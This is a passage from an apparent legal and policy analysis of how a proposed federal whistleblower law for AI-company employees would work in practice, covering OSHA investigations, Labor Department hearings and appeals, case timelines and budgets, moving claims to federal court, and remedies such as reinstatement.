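Reports of other dangers would be harder to judge. If a researcher claimed that her company had failed "to appropriately respond" to signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the investigator would need some idea of what an appropriate response was. AI companies and outside experts disagree about that. The investigator could take a novel legal question to the Department's lawyers, but the bill designates no agency with AI expertise to help with a technical one.

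The company's defense may be technical too. An investigator can easily check whether a driver missed shifts, but not whether a researcher's failed experiments show poor work or just a hard problem. Comparing the researcher with colleagues is less useful if no one else had the same task. The burden of proof helps the employee, since an employer will struggle to show that its explanation is "highly probable" if the investigator cannot follow it. But the investigator might instead defer to the company's experts, particularly if the employee has none.

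Limited staffing makes it harder for investigators to specialize. Conn Maciel Carey counts about 114 full-time whistleblower staff at OSHA in 2025, down from 145 in 2023. The agency docketed 3,352 complaints in 2025. OSHA's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would move 38 of these staff to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department, which would handle retaliation cases under the 24 other laws. AI cases would presumably go there too, with no change to the bill. A separate office could train a few people in AI cases, but its 38 staff, not all of them investigators, would still have to cover subjects from food safety to tax.

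To argue that the engineer's warning was unreasonable, the company might need to show the investigator trade secrets, such as how it stores its model. OSHA can accept them, but it should not give them to the engineer unless the company agrees or they are already public. She may get only a summary, and would then have to rebut technical evidence that she could not read. The company could also withhold the details altogether, since OSHA could not subpoena them.

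Protecting witnesses has a similar drawback. Before OSHA shows statements to the employer, it must remove anything that could identify a confidential witness, including job duties. If only four people knew how the accounts worked, almost any technical detail might reveal who spoke, and a summary without those details might not be persuasive.

The bill has no provision for classified work, which would be the hardest case. An engineer on a defense project could commit a crime by giving classified details to an investigator who lacks a security clearance, and the bill protects only lawful acts. She could start with a general description, because a complaint needs only "some details" of the report. But if the company argued that her concern was unreasonable, the evidence needed to rebut that argument might be classified. OSHA would then need both an investigator with the right clearance and the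 agreement of the agency that controlled the information.

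## Hearings, appeals and how long the Department takes

OSHA's findings end the engineer's case only if neither side objects. AIR21's time limits add up to seven months, not counting the hearing, but the Labor Department's budget papers suggest that a case reaching the Administrative Review Board takes more than two years.

### Objecting to the findings

A party has 30 days after receiving the findings to file a written objection with the Department's Chief Administrative Law Judge, and the objection counts as a request for a hearing. Under OSHA's AMLA rule, the likely model for a rule on AI cases, a party can object to the findings, the preliminary order or both. If OSHA found for the engineer but got her pay wrong, she could challenge the order without contesting the findings. If the company objected too, a single hearing would cover both objections.

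If OSHA dismissed the whistleblower's complaint, she can continue her claim by objecting. If OSHA found for her, the company's objection suspends the money awards but not her reinstatement, which takes effect as soon as the company receives the order. To stop reinstatement, the company must persuade a judge that the circumstances are exceptional by showing that her return would cause irreparable injury and that the company is likely to win. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. An AI company might argue that a dismissed engineer could leak an unreleased model, but that would address only the injury, and the company would still have to show that it is likely to win.

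Until someone objects to OSHA's findings, an employee can withdraw her complaint with OSHA's approval. After that, she can withdraw only her objection, which makes OSHA's findings the final decision. If an engineer lost before OSHA, objected and then withdrew her objection because she was tired of waiting for a judge, she would also lose her chance to sue in federal court under the bill.

### The hearing

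Because the judge decides the case afresh, a poor investigation does not have to ruin a good claim. If OSHA dismissed the engineer's complaint after interviewing only her manager, the judge could not send the case back for more interviews, but the engineer could call her colleagues as witnesses.

She would also have a better chance of getting the company's records. OSHA has no subpoena power in a case like hers, but before a judge, each side can use discovery to request documents and answers from the other. Judges have broad discretion to limit discovery to save time, so a request for her manager's messages from the month before the dismissal would be more likely to succeed than one for everything the company had written about security.

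Formal rules of evidence do not apply, which helps people without lawyers, though the judge can exclude evidence that is immaterial or repetitive. The judge can also decide a case without a hearing if the facts allow it, or approve a settlement. An approved settlement counts as a final order that a federal court can enforce.

OSHA normally stays out of the hearing, but it can join, and its examples of suitable cases include those with important or novel legal issues. The first cases under an AI law would probably raise such issues, but the Department may not have lawyers to spare. According to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Departmental Management*, its legal services had 492 full-time-equivalent staff in fiscal year (FY) 2025 and funding for 412 in FY2026.

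### The Board, the Secretary and the court of appeals

The side that loses before the judge has 30 days to petition the Administrative Review Board. The petition should name each error, because the Board may treat anything left out as abandoned. The Board can decline the case. If it takes the case, it looks at questions of law afresh but accepts the judge's findings of fact where substantial evidence supports them. If the judge believed the vice president's account of the dismissal, the Board would probably leave that finding alone, but it could correct a judge who had applied the wrong test for a contributing factor.

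The Secretary appoints the Board's members and can take over a case within 28 days of the Board's decision, whether or not a party asks. The Board's decision then has no force unless the Secretary adopts it. The Secretary must rule in writing, using only the existing record, and the ruling binds the Department in later cases. Even so, a member of the president's cabinet would have the last word inside the Department on a complaint against an AI company that might be an important government contractor. (Some employers object to agency judges altogether, on constitutional grounds.)

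The losing side then has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals for review. The Department of Labor says federal courts have upheld the Board in more than 95% of appealed cases over the past ten years. That figure covers all the Board's cases, including those on wages and visas, but it suggests that an employee who loses before the Board is unlikely to win on appeal.

A decision can become final at several points, and some of them rule out an appeal to a court.

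| What happens | When the decision becomes final | Can a court of appeals review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody objects to OSHA's findings | After the 30 days for objecting | No |
| Nobody petitions the Board | After the 30 days for petitioning | No |
| The Board does not accept a petition | When it refuses, or 30 days after the petition if it has not accepted the case | Yes |
| The Board decides and nobody asks the Secretary to step in | 28 days after the Board's decision, unless the Secretary intervenes | Yes |
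| The Secretary takes over the case | When the Secretary decides | Yes |

Under the AMLA rule, a Board decision does not become final for 28 days, so the case still counts as pending during that time. This is the employee's last chance to use the kick-out and move the case to federal court.

### AIR21's timetable and the Department's figures

AIR21 requires a final order within 120 days of the end of the hearing. OSHA's rule normally treats the hearing as ending 30 days after the judge's decision, so the limit applies only to the Board. A judge could take two years to hear a case and write a decision without missing any fixed deadline.

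The Department reports its speed in two budget documents. One covers departmental management, and the other is OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification Occupational Safety and Health Administration*. The documents use a different kind of figure for each stage.

| Stage | AIR21's limit | FY2025 result | What the result is | FY2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA investigation | 60 days | 151 days | Average age of open investigations | 185 days |
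| Administrative law judge | No fixed limit | 14 months | Apparently open cases divided by cases closed per month | 22 months |
| Administrative Review Board | 120 days | 8.84 months | Average processing time | 12 months |

OSHA docketed 3,352 complaints in FY2025 and completed 3,245 investigations. The average age of its open investigations fell from 187 days to 151, though another passage in the same document gives the earlier figure as 184. The 151-day average is about two and a half times the limit AIR21 sets for completing an investigation, but most of OSHA's cases fall under Section 11(c), which allows 90 days.

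The age of OSHA's open cases is a different measure from the time OSHA takes to complete a case. If an agency opens one case a month and spends exactly 12 months on each, its open cases at any moment range from new to nearly finished, and their average age is about six months, half the time each case takes.

The average age of open cases can also overstate how long cases take. If nine cases in ten took one month and the tenth took three years, the average case would last four and a half months. The average open case would be more than 14 months old, because four in five open cases would be slow ones. Converting 151 days into a completion time requires knowing how much OSHA's cases vary in length.

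The average age also drops when an agency closes old cases and takes in new ones. In FY2025, OSHA docketed 107 more cases than it completed, so the number of open cases probably grew even as their average age fell.

The judges' 14 months, which the Department calls "pendency", is the time they would need to clear their open cases at their FY2025 pace. This is a different calculation, but it is not a measured duration either. At the end of FY2025 the judges had 725 open cases in the "traditional/whistleblower" category, and they had closed 631 during the year, or about 52.6 a month. Dividing 725 by 52.6 gives 13.8, and the projections for the next two years fit the same formula.

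It may still be a fair estimate for FY2025. The judges received 631 new cases and closed 631, and when the backlog is steady, this division gives the average time a case spends waiting and being heard. But the category also includes disputes over wages and job-training grants, and cases that settle early. A whistleblower case that needs a full hearing probably takes longer than the average.

The Board's average processing time was 8.84 months, more than twice the 120 days. It is the only one of these figures that directly averages processing time. New appeals to the Board rose from 58 in 2023 to 66 in 2024 and 94 in FY2025, when the Board closed 73.

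### How long a full case might take

The three stages add up to about 28 months on the FY2025 results and about 40 months on the FY2027 targets. These totals are rough illustrations because they combine three different kinds of figure. They apply only to a case that goes through every stage, and many cases end earlier.

If the engineer filed on 1 June 2027 and her case moved at the FY2025 pace, OSHA would issue its findings around the end of October 2027. The judge would decide around the end of 2028, and the Board in late September 2029. At the FY2027 target pace, the findings would come in early December 2027, the judge's decision in October 2029 and the Board's in October 2030. By the time the Board decided, she could probably no longer sue in federal court, since the safer reading of the bill gives her only until 1 April 2030.

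Neither total includes the 30 days for objecting, the 30 days for petitioning the Board or the 28 days in which the Secretary can step in. Together these could add almost three months, and review by a court of appeals would add more.

The Department's targets have been poor forecasts. Its FY2025 targets for the three stages were 300 days, 23 months and 11.5 months, or about 44 months in total, but the actual times totaled 28 months. The engineer could reasonably hope to wait less than 40 months.

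There are also reasons to expect worse than 28. The judges' targets are based on closing 500 cases a year in this category, down from 631, while receiving 600. Even that depends on hiring 31 people in FY2026. OSHA's 185-day target comes from a budget under which it would keep only Section 11(c) cases, so it may not be much of a guide for an AI employee. OSHA's target for FY2026, when its budget still covers all 25 laws, is 260 days.

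### Backlog and staffing

OSHA's whistleblower investigations have been slow for years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020), an audit of how OSHA handled whistleblower complaints during the pandemic, found that investigations took an average of 279 days to close in early 2020. The same office had reported 238 days in 2015 and 150 in 2010. These averages cover completed investigations, whereas the FY2025 figure of 151 days is the average age of open ones, so comparing them doesn't show whether OSHA has become faster since 2020.

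The audit also shows that OSHA docketed 1,133 complaints between February and May 2020 and had closed 252 of them by the end of May, in 42 days on average. That average is misleadingly low because it leaves out the other 881 complaints, which were still open.

Heavy caseloads were a large part of the problem. Investigators told the auditors they worked best with no more than 20 open investigations at once, but in 2020 they had between 19 and 45, depending on the region. OSHA had filled only 77 of its 84 investigator positions. Complaints had risen 30% from the same months of 2019, and investigators were putting off open cases to screen new ones. The San Francisco region, which includes California and therefore many of the leading AI companies, had the heaviest load. Its five investigators received 471 complaints in four months, about 94 each.

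The auditors warned that delay could lead to "the erosion of key evidence and witnesses". That risk may be greater in AI than in most industries. A judge in late 2028 would have to decide what a security engineer could reasonably have believed about a model in early 2027. By then, the company might have retired the model, and the colleagues who understood its access controls might have left.

OSHA agreed with the auditors' recommendations, which covered vacancies, faster screening and a more even distribution of cases. In FY2025 it set up two "Tiger Teams" to investigate old cases that had built up in some regions, and it moved staff between its investigation teams. OSHA credits the Tiger Teams with cutting the backlog of its oldest cases by 24%, against a target of 3%. This is good evidence that concentrated effort can clear old cases. It is less certain that OSHA can keep this up, because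 it plans to complete 2,574 investigations in FY2026, about a fifth fewer than the year before. If it docketed as many complaints as in FY2025, it would end the year with almost 800 more open cases.

The budget papers conflict on how many staff the whistleblower program had in FY2025. A five-year history lists 114, which matches Conn Maciel Carey's count, but another table lists 141 and notes that the year's figures are actual staffing. This matters for judging the Tiger Teams. If 114 is right, OSHA reduced its backlog with 31 fewer staff than the 145 it had in FY2023. If 141 is right, OSHA reduced the backlog before its staff fell to 114 in FY2026, and the FY2025 results may be hard to repeat.

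Staffing is also tight at the hearing stage. The budget for the judges and the Department's three appeals boards paid for 228 staff in FY2025 and 196 in FY2026. Most of the judges' work does not involve whistleblowers. Many of their cases are injury claims under the Defense Base Act, usually from civilian contractors hurt at American military installations abroad. New Defense Base Act claims rose from fewer than 1,000 in FY2016 to 8,793 in FY2025, and 14,781 were open at the end of that year. An AI whistleblower's case would belong to a category with only about 600 new cases a year and would compete with the injury claims for the judges' time.

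### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The administration has proposed an Office of Civil Rights to address OSHA's workload. The office would take 38 of OSHA's whistleblower staff and responsibility for every whistleblower law except Section 11(c). The FY2027 budget would give it 110 staff in total and $35.4 million.

The Department argues that the other 24 laws, which account for about 30% of complaints, have slowed OSHA's work on workplace safety cases. It also expects the new office to hire and train investigators more easily who know particular statutes, "including complex financial statutes". That would suit AI cases, which need similar expertise. But the Department also plans to cross-train staff across all the office's programs, including those that handle discrimination complaints from the Department's own employees and federal contractors' duties toward veterans and disabled workers.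 An investigator who has to learn all of these is unlikely to become a specialist in AI security.

Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, dismissed the plan as "boxology" in Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). He predicted that moving thousands of cases to a smaller office with a fraction of the money would leave them "to rot". If OSHA has too much work, he argued, Congress should fund it to deal with its backlog.

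The budget figures support Miller only in part. OSHA would give up a third of its whistleblower staff, slightly more than the 30% share of complaints that would leave with them, but only about a quarter of the program's money. Miller's "thousands" fits the complaints OSHA receives, since 30% of the 14,125 it received in FY2025 is about 4,200. If the share is the same among docketed cases, only about 1,000 a year would move. That is about 26 for each of the 38 staff OSHA would give up, compared with 31 for each of the 76 who would stay. These caseloads look manageable, but the Department expects the transferred cases to take longer. The request has no time target for them because the new office would develop its own measures later.

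The move would make complaints under several laws harder to handle. Hema Steele, a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, told Bloomberg Law that complaints often combine Section 11(c) with at least one other law. An engineer who reported both an electrical hazard in a data center and a way to steal the model running there could have claims under Section 11(c) and the bill. One OSHA investigator can now look at both. After the move, two offices might interview the same witnesses and reach different conclusions, unless the Department chose one to lead. Miller said earlier proposals for a separate whistleblower office had run into trouble over how to divide the statutes.

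The Secretary can probably reassign the cases without Congress, according to labor attorneys who spoke to Bloomberg Law. Funding a new office may still require congressional approval. The language that the Department of Labor proposed for its FY2027 budget would allow small transfers of money between programs, but not to create a new one. That limit might apply only if the office counts as new. The Department's papers mostly describe it as new, while the White House's *Department of Labor* budget chapter calls it "an expanded Office of Civil Rights".

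Congress has not settled the budget. On 9 June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut OSHA's budget by more than 8%, a slightly larger cut than the administration had requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. The House bill would give the departmental management account, which would fund the new office, $241.9 million instead of the $329 million the administration requested. The $87 million gap is more than twice the cost of the office, so the Department would have to pay for the office by cutting something else in the account. Public Citizen, a consumer and worker advocacy group, urged the Senate to reject the OSHA cuts and keep the agency's budget at $629.3 million or more.

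The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five funding bills on 16 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* tells agencies to explain thoroughly any request to move funds, which would give senators a chance to question the transfer.

The government has been running on a stopgap funding law, which the House cleared on 1 September to keep agencies open through 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). It became Public Law 119-103 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding for the previous year's activities, so they are poorly suited to opening a new office. If the AI bill passed under one, OSHA would probably receive the first complaints, unless the Secretary had already reassigned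 the work.

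## Taking the case to federal court after 180 days

At the Department's FY2025 pace, the engineer would wait until about the end of 2028 for a judge's decision. She could use the kick-out to sue in federal district court from 29 November 2027, the day after her 180 days end.

### The conditions for leaving

Under the U.S. Senate text, an employee can take her case to federal court if she has filed a complaint with the Department, 180 days have passed without a final decision, and there is "no showing" that her bad faith caused the delay. She does not need the Department's permission or a finding from OSHA.

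The 180 days are a firm minimum. A federal court in Alabama dismissed a SOX case in 2008 after the employee argued that she could sue after 60 days because OSHA had missed its own deadline for findings, according to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015). But an employee who files too early may still be able to move the case to court later. The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* summarizes *Singh v. Intel*, in which an employee complained under the antitrust whistleblower law on 24 July 2024 and first asked a federal court for damages on day 175. The Board held that his case moved to court when he asked again in February 2025, after the 180 days had ended.

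Employers have had little success showing bad faith. In *Murray v. TXU Corp.* (2003), which is unrelated to the UBS case, the employee's lawyer sent the complaint to the Secretary's office in Washington instead of the local OSHA office and never asked what had happened to it. A Texas federal court held that the employer had the burden of showing bad faith and that the lawyer's conduct, though it might have caused delay, did not show it. In 2004, a Georgia court reached a similar conclusion about an employee who might not have cooperated fully with OSHA and whose settlement talks had slowed the case.

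Moving to federal court is riskier for an employee who has agreed to delay or give up that option. In 2005 an administrative law judge found that an employee had acted in bad faith by winning several postponements on the understanding that they would stop the 180-day clock, then trying to move to court as if it had kept running. In another SOX case, a district court refused to hear the claim because the employee's lawyer had waived the option of going to court. The bill bars waivers by "any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", but that wording might not cover a promise to a judge. If the engineer needs a postponement, she should not offer to exclude the delay from her 180 days in return.

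Only the employee can move the case to federal court. In September 2025, a federal court in Virginia refused to let Comcast move a whistleblower dispute out of the Labor Department (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Denies Comcast Bid to Move Whistleblower Case From DOL*, 2025). Once the employee has sued, though, the bill lets either party demand a jury.

### How an OSHA dismissal can close the way to court

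Suppose OSHA dismisses the engineer's complaint on Friday 1 October 2027, day 122, and she receives the letter that day. If she ignores it because she has lost faith in the Department, and plans to sue at the end of November instead, she will have lost her claim by then.

Her 30 days to object end on Sunday 31 October, so the usual weekend rule extends the deadline to Monday 1 November. If she has not objected by then, OSHA's dismissal becomes the Secretary's final decision. The Department will then have decided her case within 180 days, so she cannot use the kick-out. She cannot go to a court of appeals either, because no court can review findings that became final without an objection.

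She can avoid all this by sending a short written objection. The objection requests a hearing, but she does not have to go through with it. Her case would still be open on 29 November, and she could sue that day. The danger is greatest when OSHA works quickly.

| OSHA's dismissal reaches her | Last day to object | If she does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 October 2027 (day 122) | Monday 1 November | She can never sue under the bill |
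| Friday 29 October 2027 (day 150) | Monday 29 November | She can sue on 29 November only |
| Monday 6 December 2027 (day 188) | Wednesday 5 January 2028 | She can sue until 5 January |

The last row reflects *Hanna v. WCI Communities* (2004), in which OSHA issued its findings after day 180 and the employee sued without asking for a hearing. A Florida federal court allowed the suit. Objecting to the findings is still safer, since it keeps the case open while a whistleblower looks for a lawyer.

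The 30 days run from the day the employee receives the findings, which can help if the letter was lost. In January 2025 an employee of the logistics company Ryder objected to findings dated October 2021, saying they had never reached him. A judge dismissed the case as too late. The Board told the judge to reconsider because OSHA could not show that the employee had received the findings, but by then he had gone more than three years without a hearing.

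An employee can make the same mistake after a judge's decision by missing the deadline to petition the Board. The AMLA rule allows 30 days, but the SOX rule now allows only 14. In *Reitz v. Moderna* (Department of Labor, *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, July 2026), the Board dismissed a SOX appeal after the employee's lawyer misunderstood the rules and filed eight days late.

### What the missing words "de novo" could change

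SOX allows an employee to bring "an action at law or equity for de novo review". In de novo review, the court considers the case as if nobody had decided it before. The bill allows "an action against the employer at law or in equity" and does not mention de novo review.

The phrase "at law or in equity" covers money awards, the traditional remedy at law, and orders such as reinstatement, which come from equity. It does not specify how much weight a court should give to the Department's work.

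The omission should make little difference to an employee who leaves the Labor Department process before a judge has ruled. OSHA decides only whether there is reasonable cause, and the court in *Hanna* refused to treat its findings as binding. The question is harder when an employee loses before a judge, appeals to the Board and then goes to federal court for a second chance.

David Stone, a sales director at a maker of hospital diagnostic equipment, complained that a superior was not tracking or paying fees the company owed to groups that buy for hospitals. The company dismissed him in March 2006, and he filed a SOX complaint in June. OSHA issued its findings more than 180 days after he filed. The administrative law judge denied his request for discovery and ruled against him without a hearing in September 2007. Stone appealed to the Board, then sued in federal court in Maryland that November.

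The district court dismissed Stone's suit because the administrative law judge had already decided the matter, and it ordered the Board to rule on his appeal within 90 days. The Fourth Circuit reversed. In *Stone v. Instrumentation Laboratory Company*, Davis (2009) wrote for a unanimous panel that SOX's words "de novo review" required the district court to consider the merits anew. The panel said that repeating the work might be inefficient, but that Congress was entitled to value speed over efficiency.

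An AI company could use that reasoning against an employee. Courts often treat an agency's decision as binding if the parties had a fair chance to argue their case. Davis rejected that approach because it would have left SOX's phrase "de novo review" without effect. The opinion did not decide whether, without those words, a judge's ruling still under appeal could bind a court. The company would argue that Congress knew the phrase from SOX and left it out on purpose.

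In *Allen v. Stewart Enterprises* (2006), employees lost before an administrative law judge, who wrote a 109-page decision, and went to federal court while their appeal to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board was pending. The federal court in Louisiana thought a new trial would be absurd, even under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). It paused the lawsuit and gave the Board 90 days to decide, and the Board ruled against the employees.

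The employee has good answers. The bill drops the word "review" along with "de novo", and an action that reviews nothing is an ordinary lawsuit. A jury would also have little to do if the administrative law judge's findings bound it. AMLA's kick-out has the same omission, yet OSHA describes it as an "original de novo civil action", which helps the employee but does not bind a court. In *Stone*, the Fourth Circuit rejected the Department's earlier suggestion that courts should respect an administrative law judge's decision after extensive litigation.

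A court would therefore probably hear an AI case from the beginning. The sponsors could make this certain by copying SOX's phrase, and the engineer could avoid the argument by moving to federal court before the administrative law judge rules. Moving early matters more in California, where *Stone* is persuasive but not binding.

*Stone* also left open whether a final decision issued after day 180 prevents the employee from suing in federal court. Read literally, the bill requires only that the Department missed the deadline, which remains true after a late decision. The Department argues that a late decision does bar the suit, because the kick-out exists to get the employee a prompt decision, which she no longer needs once she has one, and because a new trial would conflict with the right to take a final decision to a court of appeals. A federal court in Missouri dismissed three SOX claims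 on similar grounds in 2008. The Department has the better argument, because otherwise an employee could wait for the Board's final decision and sue only if she lost.

### Claims and defendants the Department must have seen

An employee must take a claim to the Department before she can take it to court, a requirement called exhaustion. Erin Daly, an assistant vice president in Citigroup's private banking division, told the company's lawyers and human resources staff in November 2014 that her supervisor was demanding confidential information to pass to favored clients. Citigroup told her 12 days later that she was being dismissed. She sued two years later. She complained to OSHA that same day at the earliest, although SOX gave her only 180 days to do so.

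The Second Circuit dismissed her SOX claim in 2019. It held in *Daly v. Citigroup Inc* (reproduced on FindLaw) that it had no jurisdiction, meaning no power to hear the claim, because SOX sets out the complaint requirement in the same sentence that gives district courts jurisdiction. The bill has the same sentence structure, so the reasoning would apply to it too.

Other courts disagree. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Untimely SOX Whistleblower Claims*, a law firm's account, describes a ruling that SOX's exhaustion rules and filing deadline are not jurisdictional. The employee still lost because he or she complained to OSHA more than two years after the last alleged retaliation. If illness had delayed the engineer's complaint, a court could excuse the delay only if it treated the deadline as non-jurisdictional.

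Daly's other claims went to arbitration under her employment agreement, although they arose from the same events. This could happen to an AI employee too, because the bill's ban on forced arbitration covers only the rights the bill creates. The engineer might have to argue her retaliation claim before a jury and a discrimination claim before a private arbitrator.

The court complaint can add detail to the OSHA complaint, but not a new act of retaliation. In *Willis v. Vie Financial Group* (2004), an employee complained to OSHA that his employer had threatened to dismiss him and taken away his duties. The employer later dismissed him, but he never told OSHA, so a Pennsylvania federal court would not let him sue over the dismissal. If the engineer's company warned another AI developer not to hire her after she had already filed with OSHA, she would need to add the warning to her OSHA complaint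 or file a second one. A second complaint would probably start its own 180-day wait.

Courts have disagreed about how clearly the OSHA complaint must identify each defendant. Federal courts in Georgia and Illinois dismissed claims against managers whom the employee had mentioned only in the body of the complaint. The Fourth Circuit, by contrast, let an employee sue a company's chief executive and its chairman in *Jones v. Southpeak Interactive* (2015), where the complaint listed only the company as a respondent but plainly accused both men of breaking the law.

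Naming the wrong company can be worse than leaving out a manager. A Florida employee named the publicly traded parent in her OSHA complaint but not the subsidiary where she worked. The court would not let her sue the subsidiary, and she could not show that the parent had employed her. An employee at an AI company whose offer letter, payslip and badge each name a different related company should list all three in the complaint.

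The engineer may be unable to sue individual managers under the bill, even if she names them carefully. SOX forbids retaliation by a company's officers, employees and agents, but the bill allows a suit "against the employer". Its definition of an employer can include an individual, but only one who pays the employee for her work. A manager who recommended the engineer's dismissal would argue that the company paid her and he did not.

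### What happens to the Department's case

Filing in court ends the Department's power over the case. Under the AMLA rule, the employee must send a stamped copy of the court complaint within seven days to whichever part of the Department has the case, so that it knows to stop work. The employee must serve the lawsuit on the company separately.

A whistleblower should file in federal court before asking anyone at the Labor Department to close her case. In 2010, an employee with a SOX complaint told a Department judge that he was going to court, and the judge dismissed the complaint. The employee never sued. When he asked to reopen the complaint in 2012, the judge refused because the employee had no explanation for not suing, and the Board declined to hear his appeal.

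A recent ruling offers some protection against this. In *Oyola v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority* (May 2026), an employee told the judge that he was considering a change of venue but did not yet want to use the kick-out. The judge dismissed his case so that he could go to federal court. According to the Department of Labor, the Board reversed the dismissal because he had not filed anything in a district court about those claims.

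An employee must also keep responding in the agency case until she sues. In 2006 a judge dismissed a SOX complaint because the employee, who had said he was moving to federal court, did not answer the company's motion. He sued the next day, which was still in time because the dismissal was not yet final.

An employee cannot divide a complaint between the Department and federal court. In 2014 an employee sued two companies in federal court and asked the Board to keep his claims against several individuals, partly because serving court papers on them abroad would be expensive. The Board refused, reasoning that the whole complaint had moved to court. An employee with claims under several laws may not be able to move them all, because each law has its own rule for leaving the Department. A complaint under AIR21 itself, for example, would have to stay.

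### Whether to stay or leave

The bill lists the same relief for both routes, so the engineer would not qualify for more back pay by going to court. Her choice depends on cost, evidence, time and who she wants to decide the case.

The Department's process is cheaper than federal court. A whistleblower can more easily represent herself at a Department hearing than at a federal trial, where formal rules of evidence apply. The bill would make the company pay her reasonable legal fees if she won in either place, but in court she would have to pay for a longer case first or find a lawyer willing to wait for payment. If she lost, the court could order her to pay some of the company's expenses, such as the cost of transcripts.

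Discovery is the best reason to move to federal court if the company holds the evidence the engineer needs. Stone lost before the Department without getting any discovery. A federal court would normally let the engineer question her manager and the vice president under oath before trial, and it could order a former colleague at another company to hand over messages. The company would have the same powers. It could question her for a day, search her correspondence for signs that she doubted her warning, and ask for medical records if she claimed emotional distress.

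Jurors may sympathize with someone who lost her job after reporting a danger, while an administrative law judge has probably seen many weak complaints. But jurors may struggle to follow a dispute about access controls. The larger risk is that the bill does not clearly apply AIR21's burdens of proof in court. The 2020 antitrust law does, according to OSHA's rule on it. Until a court settled the question, an AI employee who moved her case from the Department to court might face a harder test there.

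A lawsuit is public from the day the engineer files it, so reporters, investors and future employers can read her allegations. The Department's investigation is less public, although its judges and Board publish decisions with the parties' names. She might prefer the Department's process if she wants to stay in a small industry, or court if she wants customers to know about the accounts. The court could still seal technical details to protect the company's trade secrets.

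Federal court is not always faster. If her company is in San Francisco, the engineer would probably sue in the Northern District of California, which also covers Silicon Valley. If the court received her case on 29 November 2027, it would have to hold the trial within about 13 months to finish before the administrative law judge, and within about 22 months to finish before the Board, at the Department's FY2025 pace. At the Department's slower FY2027 targets, those limits would be about 23 and 35 months.

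| Department's pace | Judge's decision | Time the court has to beat it | Board's decision | Time the court has to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2025 results | End of 2028 | 13 months | Late September 2029 | 22 months |
| FY2027 targets | October 2029 | 23 months | October 2030 | 35 months |

The federal judiciary regularly publishes the median time from filing to trial in each district, and she should compare the current figure for Northern California with these gaps. It also publishes the median time to close a civil case, but that would be a poor comparison because it includes cases that settle or fail early and is usually much shorter.

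Individual cases can take far longer than either estimate. Stone sued in November 2007, and the ruling that he was allowed to sue came on December 31, 2009. A customer service agent at American Airlines filed an AIR21 complaint with the Department in February 2013 and received the Board's decision in July 2026. The Board had twice sent her case back to the judges, and a judge took almost three years to decide it after the April 2021 hearing. She won back pay for a period of unpaid leave, plus $2,000 in damages. AIR21 has no kick-out, so she could not have taken the claim to court during those 13 years.

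If the employee stays in the agency process, the company can also delay her case by challenging the Department's judges. *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal court in Texas stopped the Department from continuing a case against the gas company Kinder Morgan. The court found that the company was likely to succeed in arguing that the judges' protection from removal by the president is unconstitutional. Three months later, a North Carolina court rejected a constitutional challenge by the poultry company Perdue, according to *NC Judge Rebuffs Perdue's DOL Whistleblower Challenge* (Fowler, 2026). If a court stopped the engineer's agency case this way, the Department could not issue a final decision, so she could still use the kick-out.

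As day 180 approaches, the employee gains some bargaining power to seek a settlement. Keating and Mora (2010), in *Fourth Circuit Rules that SOX Whistleblowers May Have Two Bites*, a note from the employers' law firm Littler Mendelson, warned that *Stone* could leave companies defending SOX claims "on two fronts". The agency case ends when the lawsuit begins, so a company would not defend both at once, but one that had already paid for a hearing would not want to pay for a trial as well. The engineer could show the company a draft of her lawsuit in early November and offer to settle before she files it. The threat is weaker if the company knows she cannot afford a lawyer.

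If OSHA is still investigating on day 180, a whistleblower who moves to federal court gives up a free investigation and the chance of a preliminary order putting her back to work. If OSHA has already dismissed her complaint, she loses much less, because OSHA would not normally take part in the Labor Department hearing anyway.

California employees can go to court before day 180 with a state-law claim. Federal judges in Northern California have held that an employee can sue for wrongful dismissal under state law, based on a breach of SOX, without first completing SOX's process. In *Richardson v. Fluor Corp.* (2014), one of those judges also let a worker add a federal claim to a pending lawsuit. The man had complained to OSHA under the nuclear whistleblower law, then sued his employer for disability discrimination and reserved the right to add the nuclear claim. When that law's one-year waiting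 period ended without a decision, the judge let him add it and gave the company a limited chance to question him again. An employee at an AI company could try the same approach, though the company might send the state claim to arbitration if she had signed an agreement like Daly's.

The engineer whose complaint OSHA dismissed on 1 October should probably object at once, use November to find a lawyer, and sue soon after 29 November if the lawyer thinks the company's messages will help her. If she cannot find a lawyer, she should stay in the Labor Department process and ask the judge for those messages. If OSHA had instead ordered the company to take her back, she would have a strong reason to stay, because she could be earning her salary again while the company fought the order.

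## What a successful employee receives

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee who wins at the Labor Department or in federal court receives reinstatement with seniority, double back pay, compensatory damages and any other appropriate remedy. Because relief "shall include" these remedies, a judge could not reduce the double back pay, even if it seemed excessive. A return to work while the company is still contesting the case may be the hardest remedy to secure, although it is the one the employee needs soonest.

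### Reinstatement and front pay

Reinstatement is the normal remedy for dismissal, and an employer cannot avoid it merely because relations are bad. In *Welch v. Cardinal Bankshares* (2005), which the Department of Labor summarizes in its digest of SOX decisions, a small bank gave four reasons for not reinstating its chief financial officer. It claimed to have discovered serious errors in his work after dismissing him. Its shareholders had re-elected the directors who dismissed him, his colleagues distrusted him, and someone else now had his job. The administrative law judge rejected all four reasons, finding among other things that the bank had known about the errors all along.

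An AI company would probably oppose reinstatement by arguing that it could no longer trust the engineer with its models. Under the reasoning in *Welch*, general distrust should not be enough, but proof that she had copied model files might be.

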